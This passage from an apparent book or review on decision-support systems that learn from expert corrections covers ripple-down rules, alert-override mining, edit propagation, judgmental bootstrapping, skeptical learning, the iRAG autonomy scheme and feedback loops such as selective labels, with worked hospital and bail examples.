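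Research on PEIRS's successors produced two methods, prudence and credentials, that could help a laboratory choose which reports to hold back. Edwards, one of the developers of PEIRS, tested both in 1996. With prudence, the program records the values that have occurred with each comment and warns the pathologist if a new case falls outside them, even if no rule mentions the unusual value. The warnings needed filters, for example to stop the program from looking for a menstrual-cycle entry in a man's record. With credentials, which are simpler, the program counts how often each rule has fired and how often the pathologist accepted the result, to show which rules have a short or poor history. Neither method would catch a mistake in an ordinary-looking case, so a laboratory would still need to read a random sample of reports.

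### Mining overrides for better alerts

Ripple-down rules depend on an expert who corrects the system while she works. Most hospitals have no one correcting their alerts this way, but they have millions of recorded overrides. A program can search these for situations in which doctors almost never accept an alert.

In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) studied 2,991,823 firings of 139 alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2019 and 2020. Users had accepted 12.3 per cent of them. The researchers trained machine-learning models on 2,689 facts about the patient, the user and the setting of each firing to predict whether the user would accept the alert. Given one accepted and one dismissed firing at random, the best model rated the accepted one as more likely to be accepted 92 per cent of the time.

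An editor can't tell from a prediction how to change an alert, so the researchers then extracted if-then rules from the data and the models. One rule might be that if a patient is in a hospice, users rarely accept a breast-screening alert. The corresponding suggestion would be to stop showing that alert for those patients.

The procedure produced 1,727 suggestions, of which Liu and colleagues counted 96 as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched a change that Vanderbilt's staff had made to the alert, and clinicians judged the other 20 correct in interviews. Together, the 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 firings, or 9.3 per cent of the total.

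Fewer than 6 per cent of the suggestions were helpful by this standard, so someone has to sort through many unhelpful ones. Two alerts accounted for about 92 per cent of the firings removed. One reminded staff to record that a patient had arrived in bed, and the other concerned unfinished reviews of the medicines patients take at home. Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the changes would cut alerts "while maintaining patient safety", but the study compared the suggestions with change logs and clinicians' opinions and did not measure effects on patients.

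One of the program's rejected suggestions was to switch off a suicide-risk alert for staff whose main department was a psychiatric consultation service, because they rarely accepted it. Clinicians replied that the department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate, and that the staff might need training. Another was to drop a reminder to weigh children at a hospital that mainly treats adults, where staff may have been forgetting to do it. Acceptance was low in both cases, but the suggested rules would have made failures of care permanent.

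The same danger appears on a small scale in the invented hospital. Suppose the rule about steroids and diabetes produces 40 of the adviser's 200 flags, and ten of the 40 are right. Short courses for acute pain account for 24 of the 40 flags, and only one of those is right. The other 16 concern longer courses, and nine of them are right.

| Change to the steroid rule | Wrong flags removed | Right flags lost |
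|---|---|---|
| Exclude short courses for acute pain | 23 | 1 |
| Switch the rule off | 30 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

An editor who saw only that doctors override most steroid flags might switch the rule off. Without a flag, the doctor would still catch about seven of the ten harmful orders, the same share she catches of harmful orders in general. A second look would have caught about two of the three she missed. Switching the rule off would therefore let through about two more harmful orders in every 1,000 prescriptions, while removing only seven more wrong flags than the narrow exception does.

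### After the first Vanderbilt study

Overrides with written comments give more information about what is wrong with an alert, but Vanderbilt's users write nearly 86,000 comments a year. The month after the first study, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, tested whether GPT-4 could summarise such comments. Two physicians and the model each summarised 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five specialists in decision support then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

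They rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete (3.4 against 2.7) and about as accurate (both 4.5). The usefulness ratings were 4.0 and 3.9, a difference that did not meet the study's own threshold for significance, although the abstract describes it as significant. A summary such as "patient declined" or "already ordered" gives an editor a starting point, but somebody still has to decide whether the alert should change. The study didn't track whether any summary led to a better alert.

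Manual review remains a serious alternative to mining. In Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme, clinicians and specialists reviewed alerts in ten steps and reduced unnecessary firings by 15 per cent. This took a lot of work, but the reduction was observed in practice, whereas the 9.3 per cent from mining was calculated from past alerts. When the mining study appeared, its researchers were considering a prospective study at several hospitals to find out how such changes affect patients.

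*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), a study from Alabama, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the patient had received the drug before, and whether or not the recorded reaction was life-threatening. A program trained on these responses would learn little beyond the fact that doctors dismiss allergy alerts.

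The researchers found better information in the records of drugs given to patients. In 70 per cent of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning. In 52 per cent, the patient had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52 to 70 per cent of the alerts, presuming that these patients tolerate the drug.

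The lower figure is much easier to defend. In the other 18 per cent of alerts, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and some of those doses may have caused the reaction that led to the entry. Even the 52 per cent presumes that patients tolerated the drug, because the researchers knew they had received it but did not check how they fared afterwards. The researchers call for work on how the alert could account for tolerance without becoming less safe.

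### One correction, many entries

A ripple-down rule applies a correction as narrowly as possible, while some newer systems use language models to spread one correction across a whole knowledge base.

Bosch built such a system, RAID, for a dictionary of the tests it runs on semiconductor chips. Each test has a long name made up of short codes. A language model had written the test descriptions, and some contained mistakes. In *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of the code GLS1, which the model had interpreted as "glass layer 1" when the code meant a high-precision glass layer. Every test with GLS1 in its name would contain the same mistake, and an engineer doesn't want to correct them one by one.

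With RAID, the expert corrects the description of one test. A language model infers whether she has changed the meaning of a code or only tidied the wording, and proposes a new definition. If she approves it, the system proposes a search for the other tests that use the code. If she approves the search, the system drafts new descriptions of those tests, which she can accept, reject or edit.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 240 simulated corrections to a public dictionary of drug names, using ingredients in place of codes. The model correctly classified 239 of them. For the 159 corrections that went on to the search, the system found every entry that needed to change, and in 153 cases it found no others.

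The other six corrections retrieved 139 wrong entries because one drug's name was contained in another's. A correction to rutin, a plant compound, retrieved entries for the cancer drug ibrutinib. A correction to tretinoin retrieved 43 entries for isotretinoin, and the system rewrote 42 of those descriptions, all of which had been correct. In total, it replaced 115 correct descriptions with wrong ones. The last stage of the program, which can leave an entry unchanged, prevented these errors for only one of the six corrections.

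A better search would probably prevent this particular mistake. In normal use, an expert would also see the new descriptions before the system saved them, but the simulation included no expert, so we don't know how many of the 115 an expert would have caught. Four Bosch specialists who tried RAID on real data worried about how far a change would reach, and the screen showed them only a list and a count of the affected entries. They also found it slow to review proposals one by one. An expert who has approved 30 good proposals in a row may not read the next 40 closely, for the same reasons people become complacent about other kinds of advice.

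### Corrections that become programs

A second system learns from corrections to its answers about clinical trials. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses a table of 159 records of cancer-drug trials. Many useful questions concern facts that the table implies but doesn't state, such as which platinum drug a treatment includes. The system first selects the relevant trials with a database query. Then a language model, or a short program the model has written, derives the missing fact for each trial.

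When an expert corrects some answers, the language model tries to write a program that reproduces the corrections. If there are at least six different values, the system holds back 30 per cent of them as a test. The system keeps the program only if it matches at least 90 per cent of the values it was written from and 90 per cent of those held back. For simple look-up lists, which can't be tested on unseen values, the system accepts a program that matches 95 per cent of the corrections.

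The researchers used the known right answers to simulate corrections to 299 questions. The system wrote 24 programs from these corrections and then answered 1,201 other questions. Its F1 score, which falls when the system gives wrong values or leaves out right ones, rose from 77.9 to 84.9 per cent (95 per cent interval for the gain, 5.4 to 8.6 points). When the corrections came from only half the trials, the share of right values for the other half still rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent, so the programs did more than store corrected answers.

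The gain came from a minority of the 31 question families. Only ten improved by more than a point, and 20 hardly changed. Scores on questions about dosing schedules rose from 21 to 93 per cent. Before the corrections, the system correctly answered all 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels. Afterwards it reused a program learned for a neighbouring family, and its score on them fell to 5.9 per cent. This lowered the overall average by only about 1.3 points, so someone who looked only at the average would have seen a clear success.

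No clinician used the system in the study. The corrections were simulated, so they were always right and took up nobody's time. The results show that the system can keep a correction and apply it elsewhere, but it is still unknown how well it would handle hurried or mistaken corrections from real experts.

### How far a correction should reach

If a correction is too narrow, the same mistake returns and the expert has the tedious job of fixing it again, as with patient D. A correction that is too broad is harder to notice, because it makes right answers wrong in cases nobody is checking. The expert sees that the answer she corrected is now right, so she has no reason to suspect the others.

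Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must see each learned program's test results and approve the program. This may not be enough, because the program that spoiled the anti-VEGF answers could have worked well for its own family, and its test results would then have looked fine. The expert would also need to know where else the system would use the program. Al-Dajani and colleagues leave detecting conflicts between local and national rules to future versions of their system.

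Cornerstone cases could help here, but the store would have to include answers that experts accepted as well as those they corrected. The anti-VEGF answers had never been wrong, so a store of corrected cases would have left them out. If the system had kept a few approved answers from each family and rechecked them after every change, it would have caught the fault before anyone relied on it. The hospital could do the same with its steroid rule by running each proposed exception on old prescriptions and showing the editor every flag that disappears, with the patient's outcome where known.

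## Learning from a store of past decisions

Some systems learn from a store of past cases and the decisions people made about them, without needing an expert to point out what is wrong with a rule. The oldest such method, judgmental bootstrapping, fits a formula to an expert's past decisions and uses it in her place. The formula is often slightly more accurate than the expert.

### A formula fitted to the expert

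The formulas in Meehl's comparisons were mostly based on outcomes, whereas bootstrapping is meant for decisions whose outcomes nobody has recorded. A statistician takes the facts the expert saw, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings:

rating ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

The formula then rates new cases without her.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the psychologist's ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The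 typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31, and 86 per cent of the formulas did better than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas the formula always gives it the same rating. Goldberg used an equation that separates this inconsistency from the rest of her judgement:

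expert's accuracy = *G* · *E* · *S* + *C* · √(1 − *E*²) · √(1 − *S*²)

formula's accuracy = *G* · *E*

*E* is how well the best linear formula can predict the diagnoses, *S* is how well a linear formula can predict the expert's ratings, and *G* is the correlation between those two formulas. *C* measures what the expert picks up that no linear formula can express. The averages in the study were *G* = 0.68, *E* = 0.46, *S* = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. The formula that predicts the expert's ratings therefore has an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31 in predicting the diagnoses. The expert's own accuracy is lower, at about 0.29, because inconsistency reduces it to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the insights that the formula misses add back only about 0.05.

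The formula removes random errors but copies consistent ones. If psychologists wrongly believe that a certain score indicates psychosis, the formulas fitted to their judgments will also give it too much weight. The study's pooled ratings fit this account. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

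### What the expert contributes

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked whether these formulas worked because they captured the experts' policies. He compared them with formulas whose weights he and a colleague had chosen at random, except that each fact had to count in the right direction. They also tried giving every fact equal weight.

| Prediction | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
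|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The random formulas did about as well as those fitted to the judges, and equal weights did better, so the judges' weights added nothing useful on these tasks. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had noted did.

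The advantage of bootstrapping is also smaller for experts than for beginners. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 52 tasks from 35 studies. The formulas' correlations with the right answers were higher than the judges' by 0.07 on average, but by only 0.03 when the judges were experts. The medical studies showed no gain. In a subset of the studies, correcting for measurement error and similar faults raised the medical gain to 0.35, but a hospital shouldn't count on that gain because its own measurements contain such errors.

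### Retrieving similar cases

A linear formula reduces all the expert's decisions to a few weights, so it can't represent an unusual case that she handled differently for a good reason. Case-based reasoning keeps the cases themselves. In 1994 Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it as a cycle of four steps, which the prescribing adviser could follow like this:

1. **Retrieve.** The program finds the stored cases most similar to the new one, such as diabetic patients who needed a steroid for acute pain.
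2. **Reuse.** It takes the decision from the closest case and adapts it, perhaps by changing the dose to suit the patient's weight.
3. **Revise.** Someone checks the proposed decision, by judgement or by seeing how it works out, and corrects it if necessary.
4. **Retain.** The program stores the new case with the corrected decision.

The designer has to decide what counts as similar. If the program gives the patient's age as much weight as her diabetes, it may retrieve prescriptions for healthy people of the same age. Retrieval is easier to build than the full cycle. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (Tonguthaisri, 2003) describes a prototype that recommends university courses to students, but lists adapting cases and learning from them as future work.

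A case store keeps an expert's slips as well as her exceptions. If the program reuses only the closest case, it may repeat a decision the doctor made while distracted. Taking a vote among several cases can reduce this risk. Suppose one in ten decisions about a certain kind of order is a slip, and the slips are independent. A majority of five such decisions will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the doctor has always misjudged that kind of order, all five will be wrong.

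### Skeptical learning

A system that has learned from someone's decisions can also check her later ones. In skeptical learning, the program makes its own prediction for each case but questions the person's decision only when it confidently predicts a different one. Researchers developed this method for programs that learn from ordinary people's answers. *Help the machine to help you* (2025), for example, describes a program that predicts a person's location from sensor readings and sometimes asks her where she is. If her answer looks wrong, the program can ask her to check it.

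Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, give a formula for deciding when to speak:

skepticism = *p*(program's answer) × *a*(program) − *p*(person's answer) × *a*(person).

Here *p* is the probability that the program assigns to an answer. The track record *a* is the share of past cases in which that answer became the final decision when the program or the person gave it. Suppose the doctor approves an order, and the program assigns a probability of 0.8 to the order being harmful and 0.2 to its being safe. Her approvals have stood 95 per cent of the time. Early on, when only 30 per cent of the program's objections have matched the final decision, its skepticism is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.05. Once that share reaches 90 per cent, its skepticism is 0.53. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would object only in the second case.

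The person's track record falls only when she changes her mind, so a doctor who never does has a perfect one. A simpler version, in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022), ignores track records and subtracts the probability of her answer from the probability of the program's answer. The result would be 0.6 in both cases, so an inexperienced program would object as readily as an experienced one.

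Overconfidence is a problem even with track records. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020) warns that an overconfident program may keep challenging a user who is usually right, and may not ask about new kinds of cases it could learn from. The original method partly avoided this by starting with a stage in which the program always asked for the user's answer and never disputed it.

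### iRAG: from observer to decision-maker

Mazzoni and colleagues also proposed letting such a program take over once it agreed with the person often enough, but did not test the idea. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested a version called iRAG in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*. iRAG combines a case store with a language model to answer written questions, such as requests to a software company's support desk.

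iRAG's knowledge base starts empty. After every request, the system adds the question and the final answer. When a new request arrives, iRAG retrieves up to five similar questions with their answers, and the language model uses them to draft a reply. If the retrieved answers don't contain enough evidence, the model abstains. The system learns only by adding records to the knowledge base, without retraining the model, and staff can inspect each record.

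Old answers may be out of date, so iRAG can reduce a record's score with age:

score = similarity × λⁿ,

where *n* is the number of records added since, and λ is at most 1. In the tests with age weighting, λ was 0.99861, which halves a score after about 500 new records. A record with a similarity of 0.9 that is 500 records old would then score 0.45 and rank below a new one with a similarity of 0.75. The old record stays in the store and can still be used when nothing newer is relevant.

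The system works in one of three states.

| State | What happens | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent observer | The person answers. The program drafts an answer that she doesn't see and compares it with hers. | Becomes a challenger when its score is above 0.70 after at least 30 comparisons |
| Challenger | The person answers first. If the draft disagrees, she sees it with the retrieved records and makes the final decision. | Becomes autonomous above 0.80, or a silent observer again below 0.55 |
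| Autonomous handler | The program's answer is final unless it abstains or the person overrules it. | Becomes a silent observer if a flagged mistake takes the score below 0.55, or if the person takes back control |

The person can also authorise iRAG to act autonomously at any time, whatever the score. In the autonomous state, iRAG hands the cases in which it abstains to the person, much like a program that has learned to defer.

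The score that controls these changes is called fading empirical accuracy. It is the share of comparisons in which the program agreed with the person's final decision, with recent comparisons counting more:

score = Σ λᵛ⁻ᵏ δₖ / Σ λᵛ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 1 to *v*.

Here *v* is the number of comparisons, and δₖ is 1 if the program agreed in comparison *k* and 0 otherwise. This λ is separate from the one used in retrieval. With λ = 0.9 and the sequence agree, agree, disagree, the weights from oldest to newest are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The score is (0.81 + 0.9) / (0.81 + 0.9 + 1), or about 0.63, compared with 0.67 if all three counted equally. If the disagreement had come first, the score would be about 0.70.

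### Tests with simulated staff

Mazzoni and Failla tested iRAG entirely on simulated decisions. They generated 2,000 support requests for an imaginary product, 500 for each of four quarters, and simulated three members of staff: a chief executive who was always right, a specialist who was reliable in one subject, and an intern who was reliable on easy requests but gave the previous quarter's answer when the product had changed.

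From the second quarter onwards, either 10 or 40 per cent of requests were near-copies of earlier ones whose right answer had changed, a form of drift. The researchers compared iRAG with a simpler system that used the same language model and retrieval but had no states. It either answered or abstained. They ran each version ten times.

| Share of final answers that were wrong | 10% drift | 40% drift |
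|---|---|---|
| Simulated staff alone | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| Simpler system | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| iRAG without age weighting in retrieval | 5.5–5.8% | 9.5–10.4% |
| iRAG with age weighting in retrieval | 7.0–7.6% | 9.6–10.5% |

With little drift, the three states brought no advantage over the simpler system. With heavy drift, iRAG made about a third fewer errors. It also settled only 26 to 36 per cent of requests by itself, compared with 60 per cent for the simpler system. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the language model less authority.

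Age weighting reduced errors on requests whose answers had changed but added errors on the others. With 10 per cent drift, it prevented 12 or 13 errors per run on changed requests and caused 43 to 49 on unchanged ones. With 40 per cent drift, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Letting old comparisons fade from the agreement score mainly made the program autonomous sooner or for longer. With heavy drift, this raised the error rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

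The simulated staff made the task easier than it would be in a real office. The infallible chief executive answered every request in the first quarter and the first 100 in each later quarter, which made up 40 per cent of the total. It also answered many of the harder requests in between. When iRAG challenged an answer, the simulated person accepted the draft if a language model judged it correct and otherwise rejected it. Physicians and call workers are much worse at telling right advice from wrong. The simpler system never challenged anyone, so it gained nothing from this good judgement, and the comparison probably favours iRAG.

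The language model that graded the answers also made mistakes. It accepted 247 of 1,077 answers that exactly matched ones the researchers had labelled as wrong, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table.

### Agreement and competence

All these methods treat the person's decision as the right answer. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that iRAG's score measures agreement, and that using it to grant autonomy assumes people's final decisions are reliable enough. The invented hospital shows how misleading agreement can be. The adviser and the unaided doctor disagree on 191 of 1,000 orders, so they agree on 80.9 per cent, just above iRAG's threshold for autonomy. The table compares the adviser with three other programs. It assumes that 20 of the doctor's 75 errors are slips on orders she would normally judge correctly, of which ten are missed harms and ten are needless stops.

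| Program | Agreement with the doctor | Harmful orders missed | Safe orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 80.9% | 20 | 120 |
| Approves every order | 88.5% | 100 | 0 |
| Copies the doctor without her slips | 98.0% | 20 | 35 |
| Copies the doctor exactly | 100% | 30 | 45 |

A program that approves everything qualifies easily for autonomy, because the doctor stops only 115 orders. Measuring agreement also ranks the exact copy above the one without slips, although the one without slips makes 20 fewer errors. Bootstrapping improves on an expert by departing from her decisions when she is inconsistent, but each of those improvements counts as a mistake in a test of agreement. Written answers are harder to match by luck than a choice between stopping and approving, so iRAG is less exposed to the problem of programs qualifying too easily, but it is fully exposed to the problem of improvements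 being counted as mistakes.

Agreement can also rise because the program has changed the person's mind. While iRAG is a challenger, it compares its draft with the answer she gives after seeing it. If she accepts a wrong suggestion, the program's score rises and it moves closer to autonomy. The tests couldn't measure this effect, because their simulated staff accepted only drafts that the grading model marked as right.

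### Poor early decisions

A system that starts with no knowledge first learns from whoever is on duty. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) points out that a skeptical learner is very uncertain at first, so it accepts the answers it receives, even wrong ones. Later it checks new answers against what it learned from the earlier ones.

If a hospital started such a system on a ward where a junior doctor approved steroids for every diabetic patient, the store would fill with her approvals. The program's predictions would match her decisions nearly every time, so it would be allowed to start challenging decisions. When a senior doctor then stopped a steroid, the program might present five earlier approvals as evidence that the senior doctor was wrong. Those approvals would seem to reflect the experience of the whole ward, even though the junior doctor had made all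 of them.

Age weighting would eventually push those approvals down the list, but only if better decisions about similar patients replaced them. The chief executive's first quarter protected iRAG from this problem in the tests, and Mazzoni and Failla say that later work should try a fallible person in that role. In *Interactive Label Cleaning*, the program instead shows the user an earlier example that conflicts with her new answer and lets her correct either one. A hospital could similarly ask, whenever a doctor rejected a challenge, whether the old decisions should stay in the store.

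### Experts who disagree

A store of good decisions may still be inconsistent if they come from different people. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues studied this in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023). Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each rated how ill patients were in the same 60 cases, on a five-point scale, from six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. How ill a model rated a patient depended heavily on which consultant's ratings it was trained on. The average agreement score between two models was 0.255, where 0 is chance.

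A majority vote is the obvious remedy, and it worked better when the researchers counted only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. A model trained on the votes of all 11 consultants scored only 0.254 out of 1 at identifying patients who were about to leave intensive care alive or die there. With the selected consultants, the score rose to 0.438, better than nearly all the individual models. Consistency therefore helped to identify which consultants to learn from, but even consistent consultants could disagree. Models based on two of the most consistent had an agreement of only 0.27.

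These results need some caution because sixty cases are few for training a model, and most of the models performed poorly. The consultants had also rated how ill each patient was rather than predicting death or discharge. A very ill patient may survive for days, so a model could reproduce a sensible rating and still fail this test.

A low agreement score may therefore reflect a difference of opinion between experts. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared language models with anaesthetists who graded written descriptions of patients' health before surgery. The models departed from the anaesthetists' most common answer mainly when the anaesthetists disagreed with each other. iRAG has one score for the program, whoever made the decisions. If a ward's doctors treat borderline cases differently from each other, the score may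 fall when the rota changes, even though the program is giving the same advice.

### When people stop deciding

Once iRAG has earned the autonomy to answer by itself, it stops receiving most of the evidence that earned it, because nobody gives a separate answer to compare with its own. It then records a new comparison only when someone notices a mistake and flags it, so its score stays the same if nobody checks its answers.

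It also takes many flagged mistakes to end the program's autonomy. Suppose it became autonomous with a score of 0.80 after 500 comparisons. With the fading rate used in the tests, people would have to flag about 150 mistakes before the score fell below 0.55, or nearly 230 without fading. Someone can take back control sooner, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

iRAG saves its own answers as precedents alongside those that people gave, and later drafts draw on both. With age weighting, 1,000 autonomous answers would cut the scores of all earlier human answers to a quarter. If the program began to repeat a mistake, its highest-ranked precedents could soon be copies of that mistake.

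The earlier proposal by Mazzoni and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the program learns only from cases in which it calls the person back. It calls the person back when its confidence is below a threshold, and also for a random share of the other cases. In their simple version, that share is 1 minus the threshold, so the program would send a person a fifth of its confident answers at a threshold of 0.8 but only a twentieth at 0.95. A hospital that raised the threshold would therefore get fewer random checks, so it should set the threshold and the random share separately.

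Mazzoni and Failla used blocks of review instead of random checks. The chief executive's 100 requests at the start of each later quarter gave iRAG new reliable answers and kept it from acting alone during the review. These reviews took up a fifth of each quarter's requests, and they worked partly because the imaginary product changed only between quarters, just before each review began. Medical guidelines can change in any week, so a hospital that reviewed its system only in January, April, July and October might apply an outdated guideline for nearly three months.

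## When advice changes the data the system learns from

iRAG can repeat its own mistakes because it stores its own answers. An adviser that leaves every decision to a doctor can do the same thing less directly. Its advice affects what she decides and what happens to her patients, and the hospital may later retrain the adviser on those records, which means fitting the program again to newer data. Researchers call this circle from advice to data and back a feedback loop.

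Advice can distort the recorded decisions, the recorded outcomes, or the selection of patients whose outcomes are observed. A hospital has to distinguish these distortions because one can raise the system's measured accuracy while another lowers it, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Advice that changes the recorded decision

In the shortest loop, the hospital uses the doctor's decision as the label:

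advice → doctor's decision → label → later advice

Suppose the hospital wants to know the share of the adviser's flags that are right, called its precision. The true figure is 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent. The hospital doesn't know this, so it counts a flag as right if the doctor stopped the order.

| How the doctor decides | Flagged orders she stops (of 200) | Measured precision | True precision |
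|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the flags | 62 | 31% | 40% |
| Re-examines flagged orders | 90 | 45% | 40% |
| Obeys every flag | 200 | 100% | 40% |

The adviser is the same in every row. Its precision rises from 45 to 100 per cent only because the doctor stops checking, but a manager who saw the rise would probably credit the software team.

If a doctor follows the system's advice without checking it, retraining makes the system's mistakes harder to remove. When she re-examines flagged orders, she overrides 104 of the 120 wrong flags, and a new version can learn from those overrides. If she obeys every flag, all 120 safe orders are recorded as stopped by a doctor. The new version then learns to flag them again, because the data contain no overrides to correct the mistake.

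Doctors' judgements also enter the data as inputs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives unplanned lactate tests and how often staff check a patient as examples. A model that uses these inputs may predict trouble partly because someone on the ward already suspects it. If staff came to rely on the model and waited for its warning before ordering a lactate test, the model would lose one of its best clues.

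### Advice that changes the outcome

Outcomes make better labels in one respect, because a doctor's agreement can't make a safe drug harmful. But doctors act on warnings in order to change outcomes, so there is a longer loop:

advice → treatment → outcome → label → later advice

Suppose the doctor responds to each flag by adding a protective drug instead of stopping the order. The drug prevents harm to 60 of the 80 patients whose prescriptions would have harmed them. The records now show harm after only 20 of the 200 flags, so the measured precision is 10 per cent, and each prevented harm looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrained the adviser on these records and had it flag only risks above 20 per cent, the flags would disappear. The doctor would stop adding the protective drug, the 60 harms would return, and the next retraining would bring back the flags.

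The review *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) calls this a negative feedback loop. In one of its examples, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop that low, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

In a positive feedback loop, doctors withhold treatment because of a bad prognosis and so make it come true. Suppose a model predicts that 100 intensive-care patients will die, when only 40 of them would die with full treatment. If doctors switch all 100 to palliative care and all of them die, the model's precision appears to be 100 per cent instead of 40. Nobody can tell from the outcomes alone that the other 60 patients would have survived with full treatment.

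### Outcomes that nobody sees

Decisions can also determine which outcomes reach the records at all:

advice → decision → which outcomes anyone sees → later advice

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a risk tool for bail predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released. When a judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have done either. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, using bail as their main example.

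In a hypothetical court, 500 of 1,000 defendants have missed a court date before. The judge releases only 100 of those 500, choosing people who have steady jobs and whose relatives are in the courtroom, but the data don't include jobs or relatives' attendance.

| | Missed court before | Never missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Released | 100 | 450 |
| Released defendants who miss court | 10 (10%) | 54 (12%) |
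| Detained defendants who would have missed court | 160 of 400 | 10 of 50 |
| True rate if the judge released everyone | 34% | 12.8% |

A program trained on the released defendants would learn to rate people who have missed court before as slightly safer than people who haven't. If judges followed it and released more people who had missed court, the new outcomes would reveal the mistake. But if a program wrongly rated a group as dangerous and judges detained the people in that group, there would be no outcomes to reveal the mistake. Selective labels therefore make mistakes that lead to detention much harder to correct than mistakes that lead to release.

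A developer cannot solve the problem by ignoring the missing cases either. A lender that does so can improve its measured accuracy by refusing every applicant whose behaviour it predicts badly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses an example in which a model trained only on accepted cases does best, by its own measure, at an extreme setting.

Medicine has an older name, "verification bias", for a closely related fault. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only the patients whom doctors select have the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns predicting heart attacks from electrocardiograms, traces verification bias to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. In the invented hospital, the only flagged orders that reach patients are the 110 for which the doctor overrides the flag. Six of those do harm, so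 the adviser's precision, judged by these outcomes, would be 5.5 per cent.

Outcomes may be missing for the patients whose predictions matter most. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover, and nobody can then learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared models built using different but defensible methods of filling in these unknown outcomes. The models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, but their predictions for the others differed drastically. An ordinary accuracy test couldn't have shown which model to trust for those patients.

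### Two simulations of retraining

The early evidence on the effects of repeated retraining came from simulations. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict death using data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which roughly 10 per cent of patients died. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's label from survival to death, as if doctors had withheld treatment. They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process. Wrong predictions of survival changed no labels, because the researchers assumed that those patients would die even with treatment.

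At first the models wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of the patients who would survive. When the clinician always trusted the model, this false-positive rate kept rising as the updates continued. In one test it rose even though the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, barely changed. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but its cut-off had moved, so it predicted death for more of them.

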